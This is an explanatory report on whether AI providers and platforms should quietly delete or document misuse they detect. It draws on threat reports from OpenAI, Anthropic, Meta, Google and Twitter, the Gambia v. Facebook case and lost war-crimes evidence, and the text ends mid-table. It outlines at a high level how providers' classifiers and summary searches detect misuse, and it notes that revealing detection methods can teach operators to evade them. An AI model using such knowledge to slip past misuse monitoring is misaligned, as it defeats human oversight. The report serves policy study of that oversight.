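# Deleting versus documenting detected misuse of AI systems

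## What can a company do once it finds that its AI has been misused?

Companies that run AI systems forbid uses such as fraud, hacking, covert propaganda and planning violence, and they watch for users who break the rules. When a *provider* (the company that runs a system and can see and cut off its users) finds a *threat actor* (a person or group that deliberately misuses the service), it has to decide what to do with the account and the evidence. *Quiet removal* means that the company bans the account or deletes the content without telling anyone outside, whether or not it keeps an internal record. *Documentation* means keeping a usable record of the misuse and reporting at least some of it to others, from a single authority to the public. A company can ban an account and also document the case, so the shorthand "delete or document" is a little misleading.

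Suppose a fraud ring opens a handful of accounts with a chatbot and uses it to write affectionate messages to people its members have met on a dating site, to translate the replies, and after some weeks to explain why the members need money. No message mentions fraud. *Threat Intelligence*, a web page about the investigators at Claude's maker, Anthropic, lists six steps for such a case: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen, and share.

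### From detection to sharing

Detection often starts with a *classifier*, an automated system that flags conversations likely to break the rules. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company builds its classifiers out of Claude models, each of which watches for a specific type of harm during the conversation. The fraud ring might slip past them, since writing a love letter doesn't break the rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a similar but much larger real operation. An app studio in China used Claude to pose as human singles on a network of dating apps, and its instructions to the model read like those of any ordinary roleplay service. For some kinds of use, the company therefore summarizes individual exchanges and searches the summaries for accounts that look suspicious only when their exchanges are considered together.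 It also gets leads from outside partners and publicly available material.

Investigators then review the activity to learn what the ring was doing and how. The true size of an operation may not be clear until this review. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-generated social media posts led the company to a far broader operation built around a website of copied and misattributed academic work.

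*Attribution* is a judgement, with stated confidence, about who is behind an operation. Investigators can be more confident about some parts of it than others. In a case of surveillance of Chinese dissidents, Anthropic had high confidence that two clusters of accounts belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that the actor was a contractor with government clients rather than a state body. With the fraud ring, investigators might be sure that one group runs all the accounts without knowing the name of anyone in it.

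The next step is disruption, which in practice means banning accounts. A *takedown* is the removal of a whole network at once. In its cases on weapons, Anthropic defines "disrupted" as having banned every account it could link to the actor. A ban can leave in place what the user has already built. For example, Anthropic banned a user, probably a consultant, who had built a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service with Claude's help, but the ban did not affect the platform because the agency ran it on its own premises.

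The company then uses what it learned to improve its classifiers, policies and product safeguards. Finally, "when relevant", it shares its findings with governments, threat intelligence partners and the public.

### Five decisions

That final step uses one verb for three very different audiences. The list also has no step for keeping the evidence, although nearly everything after detection relies on it. "Delete or document" combines five decisions.

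The most visible decision is whether to cut off the user's access, but a company can also take milder steps. Anthropic can steer the model's replies, warn the user or close the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that a ban may extend to the same user's other accounts, and that users can appeal.

The company also has to decide whether to keep the record of the misuse. For the fraud ring, that record might include the conversations, the account and payment details, and the investigators' notes. The company needs to keep some of it to hear an appeal or to recognise the ring if it comes back under new names. The company's retention rules determine how long it keeps the record, unless a court issues a *preservation order*, a legal instruction not to delete specified records. The company may have very little to keep if the customer's account was under *zero data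 retention*, which means that the company does not store the customer's prompts and outputs after processing them.

A company can also tell the police or the victims. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) defines a *referral* as a provider's disclosure of information from a private conversation with an AI to a state authority, without any government request. Handing over a conversation in answer to a warrant is therefore not a referral, and neither is warning a victim. OpenAI says that most of its enforcement, including bans for violence, happens "directly between OpenAI and the user", but it commits to notifying the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. A romance scam is unlikely to meet that test, even though the provider may know exactly who is losing money. OpenAI's *Disrupting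 malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam in which the scammers had ChatGPT write status reports that identified each victim and estimated how much money they could still extract. Those victims may never have used ChatGPT, and they had no obvious way of knowing that OpenAI held their names.

Other companies need different information. The dating site needs to know which profiles are false, not what was said in the conversations. An *indicator of compromise* is a technical trace, such as a web domain or file fingerprint, that lets others recognise the same attacker. NIST (2017), the American standards agency, describes indicators as technical artifacts or observables suggesting that an attack is coming, is under way or may already have succeeded. Indicators are easy to act on, but they go out of date because the ring can register a new domain in an afternoon.

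*Tactics, techniques and procedures* describe how an attacker works, at a level that outlasts any single indicator. NIST's glossary entry for the term defines a tactic as the highest-level description of an actor's behaviour, a technique as a more detailed description in the context of a tactic, and a procedure as a more detailed description still. OpenAI's investigators describe scams in general at the level of tactics: a cold contact, then a message meant to stir strong emotion, then a demand for money. A bank or a dating site can train its staff to recognise that pattern whatever domain the scammers are using.

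The company must also decide whether to publish what it found. A *threat report* is a company's published account of misuse it found, usually a set of case studies. The term comes from computer security, where NIST defines a *threat intelligence report* as a prose document that describes tactics, techniques and procedures, actors, the systems and information they target, and other threat-related information. A report can leave out sensitive details. In its cases on biological research, Anthropic did not name the institutions, countries, biological agents or techniques. The people involved were working scientists, the company did not assert that they meant harm, and naming them could have put them at risk.

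A company can ban an account whatever it decides on the other four questions. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI banned the account of a future mass shooter in Canada and preserved the conversations, but did not tell the police. Anthropic banned the Chinese dating-app studio's accounts, told the other AI companies whose models the studio was also using, privately gave Apple and Google details of the app listings, and published a short list of indicators. After finding a malware operation whose users wrote in Korean, OpenAI disabled the accounts and shared indicators with partners.

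The order in which a provider acts limits what it can do later. If it deletes the conversations when it bans the accounts, it cannot later tell the police what was in them. It also cannot take back anything it publishes. Keeping the record and saying nothing leaves the most options open, which is a reason to do it first, though storing the record has drawbacks.

### Where the decisions conflict

The most obvious drawback of keeping the records is the risk to privacy. The ring's account contains intimate replies from victims, pasted in for translation. Christakis (2026) points out in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that a single stored conversation could be referred to police, demanded by a government, used as evidence in a lawsuit or stolen. Deleting it removes all four risks, but the company then can't show later what the ring did.

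According to the legal experts in The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), technology companies generally may not reveal private conversations to third parties without a judge's permission, except in extreme circumstances such as child-exploitation images or an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. The fraud ring involves neither. Cheon and colleagues list further exceptions in the Stored Communications Act, the American statute that protects email and other stored messages. One lets a provider protect its own rights or property, but they leave open whether the statute applies directly to chatbots. A company lawyer therefore has reason to advise saying little, but may also worry about a file proving that the company knew of the fraud and warned nobody. Describing the ring's methods without quoting conversations or naming users seems to avoid much of this difficulty,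 which may be part of its appeal to providers.

Acting quickly can also conflict with investigating thoroughly. An immediate ban stops the ring from using that chatbot to write to its current targets, but it also alerts the ring, perhaps before investigators have found its other accounts. Other companies want indicators while they still work, but careful attribution takes time. Publication can take even longer. Anthropic's report of September 2026 includes activity that the company disrupted as early as December 2025. A company can avoid part of this problem by sending indicators privately at once and publishing the case study later.

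Secrecy about detection is harder to reconcile with openness. If the company explains how it noticed the ring, the next ring can learn what to avoid. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions persistent threat actors who appeared to have changed their behaviour, though a threat actor can learn a good deal from the ban alone. For referrals, Cheon and colleagues think companies must disclose in advance the facts that decide a case (the target, the means, the timing, the preparations), but they do not ask for the detection algorithm. A similar distinction would help with the related worry that people could learn methods of misuse from threat reports. A report that describes a scam's tactics gives a would-be scammer little help if it leaves out the exact scripts and settings.

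### The best case for each side

A defender of quiet removal would first argue that providers misjudge some users. The company sees only what people type and cannot interview them or conduct searches, and some of the alarming things it reads come from novelists, researchers, or people confiding dark thoughts they would never act on. It can reverse a mistaken ban on appeal, but a mistaken report may lead to an arrest, which is much harder to undo. Users also tell a chatbot things they would tell nobody else, and they can do so only if the company does not inform on them. On this view, the provider's duty is to stop its own tool from doing harm, and a ban does that. Going further, by keeping a file, calling the authorities, or publishing a case study, exposes private material to more people and reveals more about the defences to attackers, for a benefit the company can rarely demonstrate.

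A defender of documentation would answer that the ban protects the provider and hardly anyone else. The ring still has its list of victims, its dating profiles and its bank accounts, and it can take them to another chatbot the same evening. This is called *displacement*, the move of a disrupted threat actor to new accounts, another service or another place. Misuse also seldom stays on one platform. The Chinese studio used Claude for the conversations and other companies' models for the images and the suggested replies, so no single provider was likely to see the whole business from its own logs. Sharing records lets providers connect these activities. OpenAI credits a public report by Anthropic with enabling it to link an influence operation described there to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016)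 argues that, in computer security, organisations that share such information can improve their own defences and those of others. And a company that stays silent about a danger it knows of, when neither the victims nor the authorities can see it, is making a decision on their behalf.

The link OpenAI made is good evidence that publication can connect two investigations, but it is not evidence that anyone lost less money or read less propaganda as a result. Most of the arguments for quiet removal are objections to telling the police and the public about users who may be innocent. They are much weaker as objections to sending a dating site the addresses of some fake profiles.

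### How a private chat differs from a public post

Social media companies have faced a version of this choice for longer, but conversations with an AI system differ from social media posts in ways that affect all five decisions. Posts are written for others to read. Cheon and colleagues describe chatbot messages as neither addressed to a particular person nor posted for an audience, and therefore hold their disclosure to standards closer to those for counselling or private mail. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911*, a policy proposal on violent planning, notes that AI systems may also encounter private signs of a plan before anyone has made a public threat, and even before the conduct is clearly illegal. Many of the requests are innocent in themselves. The users behind the Korean-language malware asked for help with debugging and browser extensions, as any programmer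 might, and their requests took on a different meaning only because of who was asking.

The harm usually happens outside the AI provider's service. In the romance scam that OpenAI investigated, the targets saw advertisements on social media, moved to the messaging service Telegram and paid by bank transfer or digital wallet. OpenAI saw drafts, translations and the scammers' bookkeeping. It said that the scammers' inputs were its main source and that it could not verify their claims about how much money they were taking. A social media company can at least count how many people saw a post. An AI provider often has to ask someone else what happened next, which means disclosing some of what it found.

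No one outside the provider can check its account of the misuse, or give one if the provider stays silent. Governments and outside investigators have traditionally uncovered weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, but Anthropic found several by looking at its own users. Readers have already seen a propaganda post by the time a platform deletes it, and somebody may have saved a copy. If a provider deletes a fraud ring's chats, the victims still have the messages on their phones, but nothing in those messages shows that a chatbot wrote them or that the ring was sending nearly identical ones to other people.

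## What did social media platforms learn from deleting and from publishing?

In October 2018 Twitter became the first platform to publish an archive of posts from accounts it had removed as suspected state propaganda. The Los Angeles Times reported that it covered 3,841 accounts affiliated with the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake social media accounts, and 770 accounts potentially based in Iran. The archive contained 10 million tweets and more than 2 million images, videos and other media.

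### Twitter's archive

Earlier reports had exposed many of these accounts, but the full set of posts let outsiders count posts by language and date. The Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank, found that the Russian accounts had posted far more in Russian than in English, especially in late 2014 and early 2015, when Russia was fighting in Ukraine. Ben Nimmo, a fellow at the lab, concluded that the operation had begun as a tool of repression at home and only later targeted the United States. Readers could not have learned this from a few English examples, however well chosen.

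As Bastos (2025) explains in *Transparent and Accountable Platforms with Open APIs*, Twitter's ordinary data services returned only posts that still existed. Without an archive, researchers could not have obtained the evidence once the accounts were removed.

By December 2021 Twitter had shared 37 datasets from 17 countries, with more than 200 million tweets, and was adding 3,465 accounts from eight further operations. Bastos puts the final archive at 115,474 accounts and links them to 57 operations. Account counts are hard to compare, though. Bastos also describes Chinese operations aimed at Hong Kong that used over 200,000 accounts, more than the whole archive holds. This is probably because many of those accounts never posted. X, as Twitter renamed itself in 2023, warns that for this reason the datasets may contain fewer accounts than it removed.

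The Stanford Internet Observatory was among the heaviest users of Twitter's data. Twitter gave it the data for the eight operations in September 2021, almost three months before the public release, so that an independent analysis could appear on the same day. The observatory reported in *Analysis of Twitter Takedowns Linked to Venezuela, Mexico, Tanzania, and China* (2021) that one Venezuelan network of 277 accounts had tweeted 860,060 times. Renée DiResta, the observatory's research manager, later recalled in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that the platforms could see login patterns, devices and internet addresses, while outsiders could follow an operation from one platform to the next. The outside evidence did not always support the platform's account of who was responsible.

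The arrangement also produced findings that were awkward for the United States, the platforms' own country. In August 2022, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, published *Unheard Voice*, a study of accounts that Twitter and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had removed. The researchers traced the accounts across those three services and five others, where they used deception to promote pro-Western messages in the Middle East and Central Asia. The researchers concluded that the data covered a series of campaigns over almost five years rather than a single operation. Meta's *Third Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) placed the network's origin in the United States.

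Publishing so much raw data put innocent people at some risk, because Twitter might have misjudged an account or a propagandist might have hijacked it from its real owner. For accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers, the company therefore replaced the user name and other identifying fields in the public files with codes. In early 2022 it stopped releasing new datasets to the public and began giving them to a group of vetted researchers, the Twitter Moderation Research Consortium. Members saw the real account names, but they had to work for a university, newsroom or non-profit, sign a data agreement, show that they could store the files safely and promise not to pass them to governments. Twitter did not review their conclusions.

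Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022. By then the consortium had accepted about 50 researchers, and its staff were preparing at least a dozen more datasets. Three months later, *Twitter research group stall complicates compliance with new EU law* (Dang, 2023) reported that nearly all of the 10 to 15 employees who worked on the consortium had left and that its members had received nothing for at least two months. Twitter had not announced that the programme was over. X's website still describes the consortium in the present tense and offers the old public archive for download, but Bastos writes that researchers lost access to the consortium's database after the takeover.

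### Six networks and very few likes

The day before the sale, Twitter gave the consortium data on six networks that had posted about the American midterm elections. DiResta, Cryst and colleagues (2022) analysed them in *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms*.

| Network | Technical signs of origin | Accounts | Tweets | What the accounts did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10Votes | Iran | 5 | 5,832 | Mainly posed as a progressive advocacy group |
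| EvenPolitics | Iran | 37 | 109,410 | Posed as liberals and promoted a website of mostly plagiarised articles |
| Follow Back Resistance | Iran and Israel | 16 | 24,579 | Joined anti-Trump circles whose members follow one another |
| Florida Anti-Rubio | China | 3 | 396 | Posed as Floridians opposed to Senator Marco Rubio |
| LeadFromWithin | China | 22 | 255,604 | Mostly posed as Trump supporters |
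| Pro-China | China | 1,872 | 310,043 | Praised China and criticised the West in several languages |

Together the networks produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333, or 84 per cent, received no likes. The most successful tweet drew 31,303 engagements. DiResta says of such cases that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". The number of accounts and tweets measures how hard the operators worked, but in this release it was a poor guide to how much attention they got. The pro-China network had more than a hundred times as many accounts as Follow Back Resistance, but Follow Back Resistance's 16 accounts collected 1,359,772 likes, about 55 per tweet, because they had worked their way into a community that amplified its members' posts.

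Likes are an imperfect measure too. Some of these accounts mostly retweeted other people, and a like on a retweet normally goes to the original author, so the zero-like count probably slightly overstates how much the networks were ignored. Likes can also come from other fake accounts in the same operation. The numbers also understate the success of 10Votes. Its main account had only 2,244 followers, but a candidate for county commissioner in Texas shared its endorsement on Facebook, and several politicians replied to thank it, though the analysts thought most of the replies were just polite. The analysts also found what appeared to be the same operator helping to moderate a political forum on the discussion site Reddit, which Twitter's data alone would not have revealed.

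These figures cannot show whether anyone changed their mind or their vote, and they do not prove that the networks would have stayed obscure if Twitter had left them alone. DiResta argued at the time, Business Insider reported, that such networks stay small only as long as platforms keep disrupting them. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing them with similar networks that nobody removed, and the release contained none.

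The case also partly shows how Twitter found the networks. A tip from another company led it to 10Votes, and government partners flagged Follow Back Resistance. The security company Mandiant had already written about EvenPolitics, and Facebook had already removed and publicly described the other half of the Florida operation. This suggests that a platform that shares its findings can expect to learn something in return.

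### X and the 200,000 accounts

X made its next prominent disclosure nearly four years later, on 27 August 2026, when it announced that it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, including complaints that data centres raise electricity bills. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* (2026) noted that X showed some sample posts but did not list the accounts. X said that it suspends accounts that break its authenticity policy, but Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) found it unclear what X would do about these accounts.

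DiResta thought X was right to act against the network, but asked how many people had seen the posts, whether the 200 accounts were a dedicated campaign or part of a much larger spam operation that had started posting about the subject, and what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. X had not explained its evidence for the link to China either. An outsider with a dataset like the 2022 release could have answered the questions about reach and content within days. The link to China would have been harder to check, because it rests partly on technical signals that only the platform has.

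Darren Linvill of Clemson University still managed a partial check. He searched a Clemson database that keeps data from suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. According to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, he found at least 59 accounts and 90 posts, all from January, with no engagement. X had probably suspended the accounts before they could gather any followers. Linvill also matched some of the posts to a campaign OpenAI had described almost three months earlier in *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026). This is good evidence that the part of the network he found had no audience, but that part includes fewer than a third of the 200 accounts and almost none of the 200,000.

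In the meantime, DiResta complained that politicians were already describing 200,000 Chinese accounts working against data centres. The AI incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published an AI-generated summary, *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026), which treated the posts as misinformation that had harmed communities. X had not called any of the posts false. A University of Pennsylvania survey that month found that 61 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, but 90 unread posts are unlikely to explain that opposition.

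Musk's companies depend on data centres, so X had an interest in how people understood the announcement. DiResta also has an interest, because she helped build the research system whose loss she laments in the essay. But X could have answered most of her questions by releasing the posts.

### Meta's reports

Meta published its latest threat report on the same day as X's announcement. The report included a case about an Iranian network that posed as activists, students and designers in American cities. The Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026), a statement from an advocacy group, repeats Meta's figures: four Facebook accounts, 31 Instagram accounts, and about 79,400 accounts that followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. Follower counts don't measure persuasion, but they give some sense of scale, which X's much larger number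 did not.

Meta's list of its disclosures runs from September 2017 to March 2026. In the early years Meta mostly announced takedowns one at a time. It began monthly reports in March 2020 and published its first "adversarial threat report" in December 2021. From April 2022 to May 2025 it issued one for each quarter, thirteen in all. The next report came seven months later, in December 2025, and covered the second and third quarters together. Meta now reports twice a year. If it removes a network just after a report appears, readers may wait half a year to hear of it, and by then many of the operators' web addresses will be useless as warnings. Meta can avoid the delay by publishing an urgent case separately, as it did for Moldova in October 2024. The list includes no separate case since then.

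Meta removes each network as a whole, which it says makes it harder for the operators to come back. It has taken down and reported more than 200 networks since 2017, according to its *Security* page, including covert influence operations and cyber-espionage groups. Its reports have since expanded to other subjects. The March 2026 report covered scams, drug cartels and apps that make fake nude images, and the *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) includes terrorist organisations and influence operations from Russia, France, Spain, Bulgaria, Iran, Israel and Ukraine.

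Alongside its narrative reports, Meta publishes technical traces on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its *Threat Research Indicators* repository holds indicators of compromise and an index of attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures. Meta arranges the indicators by "kill chain", a model that divides an operation into stages. Another company can search its own service for a listed web domain within minutes, which it could hardly do with a narrative report. The files are less useful for checking Meta's conclusions. Without the removed posts, an outsider can't recount the likes the way researchers did with Twitter's data. For that kind of checking, Meta has relied on giving material to chosen partners, as it did for *Unheard Voice*.

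The case studies also describe only a small fraction of what Meta removes. In 2025 it took down 10.9 million accounts associated with scam centres, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). That is too many to write up individually, but Meta chooses which cases to publish, and those may not be typical.

### Lost evidence of war crimes

While Twitter was building its archive, platforms were also deleting enormous quantities of violent and extremist material, some of which was evidence. For *Video Unavailable*, published in 2020, Human Rights Watch checked the Facebook, Twitter and YouTube content it had cited since 2007 to support allegations of abuse. Of 5,396 items cited in 4,739 reports, 619 (11 per cent) were gone. The Syrian Archive, a non-profit group that records atrocities, lost more. The journalist Guerrini quotes The Economist as reporting that, by June 2020, 21 per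 cent of the group's nearly 1.75 million catalogued YouTube videos and almost 12 per cent of its roughly one million tweets were no longer available.

Neither figure measures all the evidence that platforms have destroyed. A link may be dead because the person who posted the item removed it, rather than the platform. The samples also include only material that an investigator had already found. In the first three months of 2020, YouTube removed about 6.1 million videos for rule violations of every kind, half of them before any user had watched them. Nobody outside the company knows how many contained evidence of a crime.

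Alexa Koenig of the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, told BuzzFeed that a Facebook video was central to the International Criminal Court's case against the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli. Such investigations often begin years after the events, when relevant posts may be long gone.

Human Rights Watch agreed that platforms should quickly remove posts that could incite violence, but objected that they had no system for preserving the material and giving investigators access to it. Police in most countries can obtain removed content with a warrant or court order, but international investigators have no such powers. The organisation also knew of no case in which a company had given journalists or independent groups access to content that it kept offline. Human Rights Watch proposed that an independent body store the material, as an American centre for missing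 and exploited children already does with images of abuse that companies must report.

The companies built their one sharing system to help with removal. Members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry group, exchanged digital fingerprints of terrorist content so that others could block copies. By July 2020 the database held over 300,000 fingerprints, and outsiders had little way to find out what content they represented. Human Rights Watch expected smaller companies to remove matches automatically because they could not afford to review each one. If so, one company's mistake would spread to the others. Facebook made many mistakes, and it could correct them only because it still had copies of what it had removed. In the first quarter of 2020, it restored 22,900 items after users appealed their removal as terrorist propaganda, and another 199,200 without any appeal.

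### The Gambia's request to Facebook

Keeping a copy doesn't guarantee that anyone else can use it. In August 2018 Facebook began removing, but preserving, the accounts of key people and organisations in Myanmar, where officials had used the service to turn the public against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. In 2020 The Gambia, which was suing Myanmar for genocide at the International Court of Justice, asked an American court to order Facebook to hand the material over. According to the law firm Sidley, The Gambia wanted the public and private communications, documents about how Facebook had identified the accounts, and testimony from a company representative. Facebook replied that the request was unduly burdensome and that the Stored Communications Act forbade it to release the communications.

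In September 2021, Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui ruled largely for The Gambia, holding that the statute did not protect content Facebook had deleted from its platform. Faruqui wrote that withholding this content would mean "throwing away the opportunity to understand how disinformation begat genocide" (quoted in AFP, *Facebook ordered to release anti-Rohingya posts for genocide case*).

Facebook agreed to produce the public posts and their attached data, but it challenged the order to release private pages and messages. In December 2021 Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia sided with the company in *Republic of the Gambia v. Facebook, Inc* (2021). The statute protects messages that a provider stores "for purposes of backup protection". The Gambia argued that Facebook's copies were not backups because the company had removed the originals. Boasberg answered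 that a backup is a copy kept in case of loss, and that people need it most when the original is gone. Facebook had kept its copies partly in case a body such as the United Nations lawfully asked for them. That purpose helped to make them backups, so the statute barred Facebook from giving them to The Gambia.

Law360 reported that Facebook was resisting a renewed request from The Gambia in January 2022. It also reported a later finding that the argument that American law did not cover the people who had posted the material was "unpersuasive". Facebook had meanwhile given about 1.5 million pages of documents to a United Nations investigative body for Myanmar, but The Gambia replied that this body has no power to hold Myanmar accountable. Preservation therefore helped investigators, but a country with an active genocide case could not get the private messages it wanted.

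### Why platforms delete and withhold

The simplest reason to remove a post is that it can hurt the people who see it or move them to hurt someone else. Governments pressed this point hard after March 2019, when a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, livestreamed part of an attack that killed 51 people. By 2020 the European Union was considering a rule that would give platforms one hour to comply with a removal order. Harm to viewers is a good reason to take a video out of circulation quickly but not to destroy the last copy, and the draft rule would probably have made platforms keep what they removed for six months.

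Privacy law restricts what companies may do with copies of removed content. Facebook told Human Rights Watch that legal limits on data retention forced it to delete this content after a certain time, unless law enforcement asked it to wait. The Gambia case suggests that the law does sometimes prevent companies from sharing. But Facebook objected there to sharing private messages, and it agreed to hand over the public posts. Privacy law is therefore a weak explanation for X's failure to release public posts about electricity prices.

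Platforms have faced political pressure in more than one direction. After Christchurch, they were pressed to remove content faster. By DiResta's account, within months of Musk's purchase of Twitter, congressional investigators and allied commentators were presenting contacts between platforms, researchers and officials as a censorship conspiracy, and this pressure later brought down the Stanford Internet Observatory. DiResta, who was one of the targets, denies the charge, saying that the State Department office in question sent her election project 15 relevant tips in 2020 and that none asked for censorship. The pressure may explain why other companies became wary, but it doesn't explain the end of Twitter's consortium well, because the staff had left and the data had stopped before most of the political attack began.

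Researchers also became cautious. In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published critical reports about the platform. Dang later reported on a survey of researchers who studied X, in which most respondents feared a lawsuit over their findings or their use of data. The survey found 30 cancelled projects and 47 stalled ones. X had also ended free access to its data services before the survey, so the lawsuit was probably only part of the cause.

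### Which lessons fit private AI conversations

The case for keeping a copy also applies to AI providers, and it is stronger in one respect, because a private chat has no audience and deleting it protects no viewers. Human Rights Watch had saved links to the social media content it cited, so it could count how many items were missing. If an AI provider deletes a fraud ring's conversations, no outside group has a record that would show they are gone.

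Twitter's open publication of raw material would not work for AI conversations. Twitter could release millions of tweets because users had already posted them publicly, and replacing the user names gave most small accounts reasonable protection. Replacing a name would do little to protect someone who has described their job, illness and marriage in a chat. Legally, too, a conversation with an AI looks more like the messages Facebook withheld than the posts it handed over, although the courts have yet to settle how the American statute applies to chatbots. An arrangement like Twitter's consortium, with vetted researchers and binding agreements, is more realistic, but a provider would still have to remove a great deal before giving researchers access.

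A provider can be much more open about what the user went on to publish. Linvill could connect X's accounts to OpenAI's report because both companies had shown some of the same public posts. Researchers could trace more operations this way if providers routinely released the finished posts, images and web addresses, without the prompts behind them. They could also look up how many people saw a post. If nobody has measured an operation's reach, the provider should say so and not substitute the number of banned accounts.

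The hardest problem is that an archive depends on one company's goodwill. Twitter spent four years building its archive, and new releases stopped within weeks of a change of owner. Clemson could test X's claim in 2026 because some outsiders had kept their own copies of public posts. For private conversations, the provider's copy is normally the only one an investigator can hope to use.

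## What do AI companies publish about the misuse they find, and what do they leave out?

AI companies began publishing accounts of misuse in February 2024, when OpenAI and Microsoft described how five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave each group only a few lines. That October, OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) reported that the company had disrupted more than 20 operations since January. In January 2025, Google published its first analysis of how attackers used Gemini, its family of AI models. Anthropic's first report came two months later and described a commercial network that sold political influence.

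The reports have since become much longer and now cover subjects that social media companies never had to deal with, such as weapons design and the copying of AI models. Most of what the public knows about misuse of the leading AI systems comes from these reports. Outsiders can't see the conversations, so what the public knows depends heavily on which cases the companies choose to publish.

### How five companies report

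OpenAI publishes a collection of misuse cases roughly every four months and reports some operations separately. The February 2026 collection contained eight cases, including three scams and four covert influence operations. OpenAI's case studies follow a fixed pattern. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), for example, describes who the users probably were, what they asked ChatGPT to do, how they ran their social media accounts, and what effect the posts had. It hedges its attributions with "likely" and states how far OpenAI could trace the operation. The people behind one group of accounts probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. The report omits the company's name, the number of ChatGPT accounts OpenAI banned, and the number of posts the team published.

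OpenAI and Anthropic both measure reach with the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content confined to one community on one platform) to Category Six (the widest exposure). Ben Nimmo, who analysed Twitter's Russian archive in 2018, devised the scale in 2020 and later joined OpenAI's investigations team.

Anthropic publishes less regularly than OpenAI. It issued reports in March, August and November 2025, but did not publish another collection of cases until September 2026. In between, it disclosed some copying of its models in February and published a statistical study in June. It grades its confidence more explicitly than OpenAI does. For example, it had high confidence in linking a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood to officials of the United Arab Emirates, but low confidence that a person recruiting informants among Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security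 rather than a member of the service.

Google's security analysts, the Google Threat Intelligence Group, publish about four times a year. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) appeared in November 2025, and editions followed in February, May, September and November 2026. Google also owns Mandiant, a firm that companies call in after they are hacked, so it can sometimes see an attack from the victim's side. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such source. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) for May combined Mandiant's findings with evidence from Gemini and the group's own research. The reports cover other companies' AI tools as well as Gemini, so they are a poor guide to how much misuse Gemini attracts.

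Microsoft writes about individual cases of misuse on its security blog and about threats in general in a yearly report, but it has no regular series on misuse of its AI services. In December 2024 it sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to resell access to those services, and in February 2025 it publicly named several of the people it held responsible. A lawsuit is an unusual way to document misuse because the accused can answer in court. In July 2026 Microsoft described a method of stealing data from hotel guests. Two months later, Anthropic recognised the method in the activity of a Russian espionage group that had been using Claude.

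Meta reports twice a year and publishes indicators in the most convenient format, as files that other companies can load directly into their own systems. But its reports are mainly about abuse of its social networks. Meta could not write an equivalent report about the AI models it has released for download, because it can't see what people do with their copies.

| Company | How often it publishes | Main evidence | Indicators |
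|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About every four months, plus single cases | Users' conversations and public posts | For some cases; it shares others privately |
| Anthropic | Irregularly | Users' conversations, public posts and partners' tips | Mostly private in 2025; public for many cases in September 2026 |
| Google | About every three months | Gemini, investigations of break-ins, its own research | For some malware |
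| Microsoft | As cases arise, plus a yearly report | Its customers' systems and its own services | For many hacking cases |
| Meta | Twice a year | Its social networks | In a public repository |

### Developers that publish nothing similar

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has no known series of threat reports about its chatbot, Grok. X's August 2026 announcement concerned accounts on the social network. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, four of the leading Chinese developers, have no known series either. This may be partly because they release many of their models for download. OpenAI notes that the Chinese "cyber special operations" strategy it described in February emphasises Chinese models that the operators run on their own machines. No provider monitors models run this way. But these companies also run chatbots and paid services, where they could look for misuse just as OpenAI does.

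One of the few public accounts of people using a Chinese AI service for surveillance came from an American competitor. Anthropic found that Moonshot had been forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude without telling them. One customer, whom Anthropic believes to have ties to the Chinese military, thought that Moonshot's own model was examining footage of a single targeted person from surveillance cameras in Chengdu. Moonshot has published no account of the case. The much larger number of published cases involving American chatbots may mostly reflect which companies publish, rather than which chatbots spies and criminals prefer.

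### Anthropic's report of September 2026

Anthropic's latest report covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its seven parts deal with hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons and the copying of its models. Anthropic says the cases are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse".

A typical Anthropic case study gives the operation a code number, describes the actor and the targets, explains what Claude contributed, and lists what Anthropic did in response. It often explains how the investigation began, too. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led to a propagandist in the Central African Republic. OpenAI supplied a tip about Kenya after users it had already acted against returned.

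Anthropic describes nine influence operations and rates the reach of eight.

| Operation | Category | What Anthropic could see of the audience |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian material in the Central African Republic | Four | Daily broadcasts on an FM radio station |
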